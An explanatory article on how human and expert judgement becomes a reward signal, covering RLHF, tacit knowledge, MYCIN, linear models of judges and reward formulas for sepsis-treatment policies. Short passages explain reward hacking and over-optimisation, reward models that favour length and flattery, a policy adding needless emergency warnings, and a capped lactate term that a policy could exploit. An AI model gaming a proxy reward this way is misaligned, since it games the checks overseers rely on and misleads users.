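# Human feedback as a training signal, and why expert judgement is hard to formalise

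## How human judgement becomes a training signal

In machine learning, human feedback is information from people about how well a system has done a task, in a form that a training procedure can use. It may be as small as a click on a thumbs-up button or as large as a rewritten essay. Developers use it when nobody can write a program that checks the work. A program can check a sum, but it can't check in the same way whether a reply to a worried patient was good, so developers have to ask a doctor. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this difficulty as central to the field: nobody can state what people want from a model's outputs precisely enough to optimise against it, so developers use data about people's preferences instead.

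Formalising an expert's judgement means turning it into something a training procedure can apply without the expert present. This usually loses part of the judgement, and the system is then trained heavily on what remains.

### The training loop

The usual way to train on such feedback is reinforcement learning, a method of improvement by trial and score. The system in training is the policy: a rule that, for any situation, gives a probability to each thing the system might do or write next. For a chatbot the situation is the conversation so far and the output is a reply. Training repeats the same steps many thousands of times:

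1. The policy takes a prompt and produces an output, or several.
2. Each output gets a number, the reward. People are too slow to score every output, so a program usually does it. The program may be a formula, a model that applies a checklist, or a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to predict the score people would give.
3. The training procedure adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less.

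Suppose a policy writes four replies to one question, and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A common procedure subtracts the average, 0.5, from each score, which leaves −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. Training then makes the last two replies more likely and the first two less likely, with larger differences producing larger adjustments. In symbols, the procedure looks for the policy π that maximises the average of r(x, y), where x is a prompt, y is an output drawn from π, and r is the reward. The calculation uses only the score, so a reply that scored 0.6 for a sound diagnosis in clumsy prose gets the same adjustment as one that scored 0.6 for a vague diagnosis in good prose.

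Many tasks take more than one step. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the method as a framework for sequential decisions under uncertainty with delayed consequences. For example, a drug given at noon may show its effect at midnight. The policy is then trained to maximise the total reward over the whole sequence, and someone has to decide how much an encouraging sign along the way should count.

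When an expert writes an example answer, developers can skip the scoring loop and train the policy to imitate that answer.

### Eight forms of feedback

| Form | What it asks of the expert | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | State in advance what to do or conclude under given conditions | General knowledge that the expert can put into words |
| Numerical formula | Choose the quantities that matter and put a weight on each | Trade-offs between things someone can measure |
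| Comparison | Pick the better of two outputs | An overall preference, including parts the expert could not explain, but no reasons |
| Rating | Give one output a score, or a thumb up or down | An overall verdict on a scale, again without reasons |
| Rubric | List the criteria of a good answer, usually with weights, for a grader to mark as met or not met | Separate, stated reasons, as far as the list goes |
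| Correction or edit | Rewrite the faulty part | The place of the fault and one acceptable repair |
| Demonstration | Do the task | A whole example of good work, with no sign of which features made it good |
| Written comment | Explain in ordinary words what is right and wrong | Reasons, exceptions and doubts, if something can turn prose into a reward |

Chatbot developers commonly use comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. The intuition, according to Lambert, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a comparison doesn't measure answers against a fixed standard, so both may be wrong. Developers also need a statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, to turn wins and losses into scores.

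Forms of feedback differ in how much information they can carry. A choice between two answers, with no ties, carries at most one bit. A five-point rating carries at most 2.3 bits, and a list of twenty yes-or-no criteria at most twenty, though in practice criteria overlap and the true figure is lower. Developers sometimes discard part of what they collect. In some early chatbot work, people marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, but the developers, as Lambert notes, reduced the mark to a win or loss before training the reward model. Comments and word-by-word feedback give a richer signal but are more complicated to collect.

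Even when experts only choose between two answers, they follow written instructions. The buyer and supplier of the data agree on these first, and Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Someone else may therefore have decided whether accuracy matters more than tone before the expert sees either answer.

### One doctor's judgement, in four stages

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has had heartburn for three days, mostly when he climbs the stairs, and asks which antacid to buy. The chatbot gives a clear, friendly comparison of antacids and suggests seeing a doctor if the heartburn lasts two weeks. A company pays a doctor to judge the reply.

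The clinician reviewing the reply notices that the patient's chest burns when he exerts himself. This may be a heart problem, and the reply should have sent him for urgent care. She also has the impression that he is playing it down, but she has only his text, whereas in her clinic she would see his colour and hear his breathing. This is also her thirtieth reply of the afternoon, and she could easily skim past his mention of the stairs. Her feedback can't reflect anything she misses.

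She can easily state the point about effort, and any colleague could apply it. She would find it harder to say what in his message made her think he would put off calling for help unless the first sentence told him to.

If the rater is comparing this reply with another that also missed the stairs, she still has to pick one, and the form records only her choice. If she gives it two out of five, another reply might get the same score for bad grammar. A rubric might include the criterion "recommends urgent assessment" but have no line for where in the reply the recommendation appears.

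The policy usually learns from the doctor's record through a reward model or a grader, which has to generalise from thousands of such records. Suppose the replies that doctors preferred tended to be longer and to mention emergency care. The reward model may then reward length and mentions of emergencies, and the policy will learn to add a warning to every answer about an upset stomach, even when this doctor would have recommended the antacid. Errors of this kind are common. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models, and adds that the criteria given to labellers often don't cover flattery, or many of the other biases.

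Which fix can work depends on where in the process information is lost. If the doctor skimmed past a symptom, a longer rubric will not help. Nor will a more careful doctor correct a reward model that gives higher scores to longer answers.

### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave a classic description of the kind of trouble the doctor has in explaining her impression. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he started from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". He could say that he knew how to ride a bicycle or swim, but that did not mean he could tell how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. In a later book, *The Tacit Dimension*, he restated this as the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

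Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person who attends focally to one thing, such as a patient's condition, relies on many particulars of which she has only subsidiary awareness, such as a choice of words or a hesitation. People can tell what they attend to focally, but they are uncertain or quite ignorant of the things they merely rely on. "What is subsidiarily known is tacitly known," Polanyi wrote, and he extended the term to the act of putting the particulars together. He also held that turning one's whole attention to a single particular destroys its meaning, because the meaning lay in what it contributed to the whole.

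If he was right, a doctor asked to list her cues has to reconstruct them, and she may well give the textbook's reasons instead of the ones that led to her judgement. For the purposes of feedback, tacit knowledge is what a person uses in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. Its opposite is articulable knowledge, which someone can state well enough for another person or a model to apply.

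Experts could put much of what they leave out into words, and omit it only because their colleagues already know it. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes how Bettina Blass, a German journalist, spent a year and a half with a start-up whose tool turns press releases and police notices into news articles. She had to write out a rule every journalist knows, that news stories take the form of an inverted pyramid, with the most important facts first. Other knowledge is hard to put into words at all, and the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge into kinds partly by this distinction. An outsider can't easily tell the two apart, because in both cases the expert's verdict departs from the written criteria. The obvious test is to ask for more criteria and see whether they then match the expert's verdicts. Comparisons and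 demonstrations partly avoid the problem, since a doctor can choose the better reply, or write one, without explaining her reasoning.

### When the score stops tracking the work

A proxy reward is a stand-in for what people want, and nearly every reward that comes from human feedback is one. A proxy can work well for a long time.

Suppose a helpline manager wants callers' problems solved but can only count closed calls. Each operator closes six calls an hour and solves five problems. The manager offers a bonus per closed call, using closed calls as a proxy for solved problems. The bonus helps at first, because operators drop the small talk and look up answers faster, and soon they close eight calls an hour and solve six problems. Then they begin to rush. At twelve calls an hour they solve only five problems again, although the bonus keeps rising. This is over-optimisation: they have pushed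 the proxy past the point where a higher score still brings better work. Some operators then find that they can hang up on difficult callers and log the calls as closed. This is reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in a way that those who set it would never accept as good work. Over-optimisation can happen without reward hacking, as it does when operators only rush.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The manager chose closed calls as the measure because they correlated with solved problems, given how operators behaved at the time. The bonus led operators to behave in ways the manager had never observed, where nothing maintained that correlation. Reinforcement learning also pushes a policy towards behaviour that nobody had observed when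 the measure was chosen, and it tries far more variations than any group of employees would.

### Measuring how far experts agree

A second doctor might have judged the antacid reply differently. Expert agreement is how often qualified judges give the same verdict on the same item, and the simplest measure is the raw percentage. Suppose two doctors each read 100 replies and mark whether one criterion is met:

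| | Doctor B: met | Doctor B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: met | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Doctor A: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 replies, so raw agreement is 80%. But both say "met" most of the time, and two people who did so at random would often coincide. With these totals, chance alone would have both say "met" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of replies and both say "not met" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 68% agreement altogether. Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the judges achieved:

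κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If each doctor had marked exactly half the replies "met", the same 80% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Kappa can also mislead, so it is best read alongside raw agreement. If both doctors marked the same 94 of 100 replies "met" and each marked a different three of the rest "not met", they would agree on 94% of replies but have a kappa slightly below zero, because two doctors who each mark 97% of replies "met" would agree on slightly more than 94% by chance.

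Agreement between experts matters for training because it provides a standard for evaluating automatic graders. If two doctors agree on 80% of items, a model that agrees with either of them on 80% does about as well as another doctor. Neither figure shows who is right or why the doctors differ. One of them may have made a mistake, the criterion may be vague, or the two may hold different standards of care. Averaging their verdicts is a sensible way to reduce the effect of mistakes, but if their standards differ, it produces a score that neither doctor would defend.

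### Who supplies the judgements in 2026

AI companies now buy professional judgement by the hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier as middlemen that supply coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to developers including OpenAI and Meta. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article carried by Malaysia's The Star, reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

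The advertised rates are high. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reported offers of $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that civil rights attorneys were offered $400. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives Mercor's average as $105, with up to $350 for psychiatry and $50 for generalists who check search results. Hourly rates are a poor guide to earnings, however. Mercor's total daily pay works out to roughly $133 per contractor, or little more than an hour's work at the average rate.

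Workers' accounts fit that arithmetic. Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge. A Longreads summary of the feature calls the work precarious and exploitative, and mentions productivity metrics that workers find mysterious. Of the four journalists in the Reuters Institute article, one lost her place at Elon Musk's xAI when her contract ended after six months, and another, paid by the task, found the competition for assignments exhausting. Two of the four said that journalism usually paid better. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the privacy group noyb moved to file complaints over how Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, tracks its 900,000 workers.

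These conditions affect the feedback. Someone paid by the task has a reason to read each answer quickly, and a doctor who reads quickly misses the stairs. Outsiders can seldom find out how often this happens. CBS News reported that job postings typically do not name the developer and that workers must sign non-disclosure agreements. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

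## Medical expert systems: writing down what doctors know as rules

In the 1970s a group of doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University tried to put a specialist's judgement into a computer program one rule at a time. Their program, MYCIN, advised on antibiotics for patients with severe infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It was an expert system, a program meant to solve problems as well as a specialist by applying a store of written knowledge. MYCIN's knowledge came from doctors, with some help from journals and patient records, and someone had to type in every rule. Because the program learned nothing from scores or examples, it is a good test of how much experts can put into words.

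Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, built the first version of MYCIN with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and two doctors, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. Buchanan and Shortliffe later collected the project's papers in a book, *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), which includes frank accounts of what went wrong.

### Interviewing the doctors

Cohen and Axline were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. According to one chapter of the book, *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, it was "totally useless" to ask them for everything they knew. The researchers got further by discussing a particular difficult patient and pressing the doctors to justify each question or decision. From the answers, they picked out small inferences that could each stand as a rule. Shortliffe put these into a working prototype, and *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits much of the early success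 to how quickly he could show the doctors the consequences of what they had said at each meeting.

*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter, reproduces the entry of Rule 200 in 1974. In plainer words, the rule was:

- **If** the organism came from the patient's blood,
- **and** it is a rod-shaped bacterium that a standard stain marks as Gram-negative,
- **and** it grows without oxygen,
- **and** it probably entered the body through the gut,
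- **then** it is probably a *Bacteroides* (confidence 0.9).

The program prompted the user to rate the certainty of the conclusion from 1 to 10. The user typed 9, which MYCIN stored as 0.9. The finished system held about 450 such rules and 1,000 further facts in tables. In a consultation, it worked backwards from possible conclusions. To test whether the organism was a *Bacteroides*, it looked up the rules with that conclusion, checked their conditions, and prompted the user for any information it could not derive from other rules.

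### Certainty factors

The 0.9 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly a rule's conditions support its conclusion or, if negative, count against it. The researchers needed one because the doctors kept saying that a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a diagnosis. The factor was meant to be the share of remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a doctor thought a diagnosis 20% likely before a test result and 60% likely after, the factor would be (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5.

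When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them as

a + b(1 − a)

A first rule with a factor of 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and a second rule with a factor of 0.4 closes 40% of that gap. The combined factor is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, whichever rule comes first. More support always raises the total, but never above 1.

The formula treats each piece of evidence as independent of the rest, which it often isn't. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, and MYCIN could count the overlap twice unless the rule-writers had allowed for it. David Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with how the program combined them.

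The doctors also put more into the certainty factor than its definition allowed. The closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, concedes that it mixed the strength of the evidence with the consequences of being wrong. One rule told MYCIN to consider *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns but left out several other bacteria that also infect burns. *Pseudomonas* was given more weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The certainty factor also included the rule-writer's doubt about the rule itself. In principle the researchers could have asked for a separate number for each of the three, but the specialists were not willing or able to supply them.

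Victor Yu, the doctor who wrote the meningitis rules, often had trouble choosing the numbers. MYCIN ignored any condition whose factor was 0.2 or less, so Yu gave weak clues factors such as 0.05 or 0.1. One would not count, but several together would. Two clues at 0.1 make 0.19, which falls short, and three make 0.27. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* prints the emails in which his colleagues argued about this in 1976. William Clancey, a student on the project, objected that the program would add up any set of clues, including combinations that would make a doctor question the patient's record. Yu could have written a separate rule for each sensible combination, but that would have taken far more rules. Another colleague, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system.

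In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered by rounding every one in the system to coarser scales and checking the results on ten meningitis cases. With steps of 0.1 or 0.2, the recommended treatment did not change in any case. With steps of a quarter or a third it changed in one case, and when they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1 it changed in three. At that coarsest setting, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine of the ten cases. Treatment changed less often partly because one drug often covers many organisms.

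### The blinded evaluation of 1979

The same ten cases came from a formal test of MYCIN's advice. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know the system's methods chose ten difficult meningitis patients from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious-disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the ten prescriptions for each patient without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

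| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
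| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The significance test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which would probably be true of any group that included the student. Ten cases are too few to show whether MYCIN was better or worse than the specialists, but they are enough to show that a few hundred rules could produce prescriptions that outside experts accepted about as often as those of good specialists.

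The 65% also reflects disagreement among the evaluators, which led them to reject 44.5% of the Stanford specialists' prescriptions too, so it doesn't mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four would have added a second drug and marked penicillin alone unacceptable.

The eight people from Stanford never saw the patients. Like MYCIN, they worked from summaries that someone else had compiled from hospital records. The evaluation therefore measured how well MYCIN drew conclusions from findings, but it could not measure whether a doctor using the program would have noticed those findings.

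### Why no hospital used it

The researchers had planned to test MYCIN on the wards but never did. They stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978, before the evaluation appeared in print. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. Doctors had to type 50 or 60 answers per consultation, including some data already stored on other computers in the same building. They could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. They preferred to phone a specialist. The computers that could run MYCIN were expensive, and the program covered only meningitis and blood infections. After the first three years, the project found funding only for its research on artificial intelligence.

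The researchers expected a program that performed well on a real medical problem to find users without much further help, and they later called this naive. But MYCIN's failure to reach patients is poor evidence that its rules were bad.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The slow part of building an expert system was getting knowledge out of the expert and into usable form. This problem is called the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", a phrase usually credited to Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded DENDRAL, an earlier expert system for chemistry. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, a chapter about two systems built with MYCIN's software, called the bottleneck "well-known and crucial".

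The doctors left out some facts because they were too obvious to mention, such as that men don't have amniotic fluid. When John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, deliberately told MYCIN that a male patient's sample came from amniotic fluid, the program accepted it.

The doctors also gave conclusions without the reasons behind them. One rule barred tetracycline for children under eight but omitted the reason, which is that the drug stains developing teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to accept stained teeth to save a child's life, but a program with only the rule can't. Such omissions hardly affected MYCIN's performance on ordinary cases, so the evaluation did not expose them. They became apparent when Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on the same rules. Contrary to the researchers' assumption, knowledge good enough for treating patients was not good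 enough for teaching students, because the rules did not include their justifications or separate the important conditions from those that only gave context. The rules also followed a diagnostic strategy that nobody had written down.

Clancey's remedy was to state the missing parts separately. He argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that a system is easier to understand and change if its builders spell out the structure of the subject, the strategy of diagnosis and the support for each rule. He rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge this way in a program called NEOMYCIN. The closing chapter describes the approach as promising but cites only limited experience with it.

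Maintenance was hard for a related reason. Experts often needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty factor, and sometimes they had to understand how the program would use the new rule. The researchers had hoped that experts could add a rule without reading the rest. Expressing the same knowledge in different rules could also change the result. Suppose a doctor thinks that any of three signs supports a diagnosis with a strength of 0.5, and that seeing all three adds nothing. MYCIN's builders encouraged people to split such a statement into three rules, which would give a patient with all three signs a score of 0.875 instead of 0.5.

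After each set of changes, someone had to rerun old cases to check whether anything had broken. When experts used different concepts, the team had no tool for reconciling them, and it appointed a "czar" to keep the knowledge base consistent. This work took time from people who had other jobs.

### What a formula can recover

Psychologists had found before MYCIN that some expert judgements are surprisingly easy to reproduce, and that the reproduction can be better than the original. These findings count against the view that expertise resists formalisation, though MYCIN's history can look like support for it, as a believer in tacit knowledge might expect.

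Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each read the personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The test gave 11 scores per patient. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on these scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The resulting formula was a model of the judge, built without using the patients' true diagnoses. He then measured how well the psychologists' ratings and their models' predictions correlated with those diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical psychologist reached 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that the model did better than its psychologist in 26 of the 29 cases.

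Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A clinician gets tired or distracted and may rate the same profile differently on another day, whereas the formula applies the same weights every time. He set out the comparison in two equations:

accuracy of model = G × Rₑ

accuracy of judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the true diagnosis (0.46). Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings (0.77 on average), and G is how closely the two sums agree (0.68). C is how much real insight the judge's departures from the formula contain (0.08).

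The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. For the judge, multiplying by 0.77 lowers this to 0.24, and the second term, which reflects the clinicians' insight, adds back a little under 0.05. The clinicians saw something the formula missed, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that insight. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings, most of the random error cancelled out. The average scored 0.35 and the model of it scored 0.33, so a formula does not always improve on experts.

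Dawes reported a more extreme result. Psychology faculty at the University of Oregon had rated 111 of their graduate students, and Dawes tried to predict those ratings from each student's entrance exam score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. A formula with statistically fitted weights correlated 0.38 with the faculty ratings when tested on students it had not been fitted to. Giving the three measures equal weights raised the correlation to 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty ratings, although Dawes had only 23 students for this comparison, and the data did not include rejected applicants.

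Dawes takes his medical example from a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity. All the patients later died. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing and recording relevant information but poor at combining it.

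These results apply when someone can record the cues as numbers and when higher values of a cue generally point in the same direction. They also come from comparing the expert and the formula on the same information. A formula could not have helped the patient with heartburn in the earlier example if nobody had recorded that his chest hurt on the stairs.

### What experts can report

Sometimes experts cannot readily name the cue either. Sexing day-old chicks is a standard example, because professionals take years to master it and often cannot explain how they do it. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar worked with a veteran sexer to find out what to look for. They showed novices 18 photographs of chicks' genital regions and asked them to identify the sex of each chick. The novices then read short instructions on where to find one small structure and how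 its shape differed between males and females. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 84%, comparable with a sample of professionals.

The novices did not become professionals, who handle live chicks at great speed, and the photographs already showed the right spot. Still, once someone had found the right feature, a short text could explain much of the supposedly inexpressible skill. The professionals' inability to explain their skill had been weak evidence that no explanation existed.

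Even when people can explain a choice, a sincere and sensible explanation can be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Position strongly affected their choices, with 40% choosing the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, and that they are right only when the plausible cause is also the real one. The shoppers had no good reason to report because the stockings were identical, so the experiment can't show how often doctors make the same mistake.

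Experts often know which cues matter and which way each one points. They are worse at reporting how much weight they give each cue, and at giving it the same weight every time. MYCIN's builders asked doctors for both the cues and the weights. Yu had the most trouble with the weights, yet Clancey and Cooper found that rounding them heavily seldom changed the recommended treatment, much as Dawes found that equal weights still predicted well. Even the cues were hard to get through general questions, but Cohen and Axline could name them when discussing a particular patient.

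## Sepsis treatment: scoring a patient's progress with a hand-written formula

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body responds badly to an infection. MYCIN could advise on the antibiotics, but an intensive-care doctor must also keep blood flowing to the organs. Doctors do this mainly by giving fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much fluid can fill the lungs, and vasopressors can damage the heart and circulation. Doctors adjust the doses every few hours and disagree about the best strategy.

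Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to look for better ways of treating sepsis. MYCIN's builders asked doctors what to do, whereas these researchers need a formula for how well a patient is doing. Training then searches for the doses that lead to the highest scores. Most of the expert judgement in such a system is in that formula, which serves as the reward.

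### Learning without experiments

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a policy on the records of 17,898 patients. They divided each stay into four-hour windows and described each window with 48 numbers, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. In each window the policy chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible combinations. A neural network learned to estimate the total reward that would follow each combination, and the policy picked the combination with the highest estimate.

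A sepsis policy can't experiment with doses on patients the way a chess program can try strange moves, so it has to learn from the doses that doctors happened to give. Doctors give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, who die most often, and a network could easily treat the drug as the cause of those deaths. Adjusting for the recorded measurements helps, but not if the doctor was reacting to something nobody recorded, such as how pale the patient looked.

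### Three common rewards

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes three rewards that researchers commonly use. All three give points at the end for survival and deduct them for death.

| Reward | Points during treatment | What clinicians know that it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | None | How well survivors recovered, and how hard each case was |
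| SOFA and lactate | Points for falls in an organ-failure score and in blood lactate | How much treatment the improvement took, and other causes of a change in either number |
| NEWS2 | A deduction for abnormal vital signs | Most blood tests, and whether drugs are holding the vital signs up |

Survival is the outcome that matters most, but a reward that arrives only at the end makes it hard to tell which decisions helped. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, point out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment. A survival reward also gives the same score to a patient who goes home healthy and one who will need dialysis for life.

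SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, gives up to four points for each of six organ systems, so 24 is the worst score. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Together they provide feedback every few hours, but doctors interpret both with care. The SOFA points for circulation depend partly on the dose of vasopressor, so starting a patient on a vasopressor they need can worsen the score. Lactate also rises when a patient receives adrenaline or has a failing liver.

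Ward staff in Britain use NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score, to notice when patients are getting worse. A normal blood pressure scores the same in NEWS2 whether the patient maintains it unaided or only with a large dose of vasopressor. Any doctor who looked at the drug chart would treat those two patients very differently.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Its reward depended only on whether the patient lived, which Xu and colleagues report as +100 for survival and −100 for death. Komorowski's team estimated that the system's treatment choices had a higher average value than the doctors'. In a separate set of patients, they found that mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched those the system recommended.

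That last finding is weaker evidence for the policy than it looks. Suppose a useless policy recommended a modest dose for everyone. Doctors would have given modest doses to patients who were never very ill, most of whom lived, and large doses to those who were dying. Mortality would still be lowest where the doctors' doses matched the policy's.

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested how stable such policies are in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* They trained a similar system on 7,956 patients and changed one design decision at a time: short-term or long-term rewards, one-hour or four-hour windows, and the network's random starting point. The learned treatments were sensitive to all of these choices. Some of that is reasonable, since a different reward ought to produce a different policy. But the random starting point has nothing to do with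 the patient, so it should not change the recommended dose.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the AI Clinician as a baseline in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*. Under their safety rules, 2.34% of its choices counted as extreme overdoses, compared with 0.19% of the doctors' choices.

### One formula, worked through

Wu and colleagues trained a language model, SepsisAgent, to choose the doses. Their reward for each four-hour window was:

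reward = C₀ × (1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, otherwise 0) + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

The weights were C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the lactate term always stays between −2 and 2. At the end, the formula added 15 if the patient survived and subtracted 15 if the patient died.

Suppose that in one window a patient's SOFA falls from 8 to 7 and lactate falls from 3.0 to 2.5 millimoles per litre:

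- SOFA term: −0.125 × (−1) = +0.125
- Lactate term: −2 × tanh(−0.5) ≈ +0.92

A half-unit change in lactate therefore counts more than seven times as much as a one-point change in SOFA, the organ-function score. Laboratories usually report lactate to one decimal place, and even the smallest fall they can report, 0.1, earns about 0.20, which is more than the reward for a point of SOFA.

Because the lactate term is capped, it can reward a slow recovery more than a fast one. If lactate falls from 3.0 to 1.0 in one window, the formula adds 1.93 to the patient's score. If lactate instead falls by 0.5 in each of four windows, the formula adds 3.70, nearly twice as much, even though doctors take a fast fall as a good sign. If the second patient's lactate then jumped back to 3.0 in a single window, the formula would subtract only 1.93, leaving a net gain of 1.77 with lactate back where it started.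 A real policy probably can't control lactate precisely enough to exploit this, but no doctor would have designed the formula to work this way. The SOFA term doesn't have this flaw, because its gains and losses cancel.

The first term deducts the same 0.025 whether a patient's SOFA score stays at 2 or at 20, although Raghu and colleagues, who devised the formula, wrote that a good reward should penalise high scores.

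Wu and colleagues added a penalty of 10 for breaking treatment guidelines, then limited the total for an episode to between −20 and 20 before rescaling. If the other terms add up to zero, a death brings the total to −15, so also breaking the guidelines lowers it by only 5 more.

The paper includes a transcript in which SepsisAgent decides how much fluid to give a 76-year-old man with a lactate of 2.6 and an acceptable blood pressure. It tested three doses on a simulator, a neural network that predicts how a patient will respond. For a low dose, the simulator predicted a lactate of 2.3 and an oxygen saturation of 99.5%. For a very high dose, it predicted a lactate of 1.3 and a saturation of 90.2%. SepsisAgent chose the very high dose and gave the fall in lactate as one of its reasons.

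Under the formula, the lactate term is worth about 0.58 for the low dose and 1.72 for the very high one, a difference equal to nine points of SOFA. A doctor might worry that the low oxygen meant fluid in the lungs, but the formula has no separate term for oxygen saturation. Guidelines do recommend early fluid for patients with poor blood flow, so the choice is defensible, and one transcript isn't enough to establish that the formula caused it. The simulator's predictions are also doubtful. It predicted that a medium dose would raise lactate to 2.8 but that both a smaller and a larger dose would lower it. Four hours later it produced a negative level for a liver enzyme, which is impossible.

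### Who chose the ratio

Raghu and colleagues chose the three weights in 2017 after trying several settings. They wanted the step-by-step rewards to stay small enough not to outweigh the 15 points for survival. They capped the lactate term because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average one. Neither reason addresses how large a change in lactate should count as much as one point of SOFA. Two members of the team, Komorowski and Leo Celi, are intensive-care doctors, so the team was qualified to judge that ratio, but the paper reports no survey of doctors and no patient outcomes to support it.

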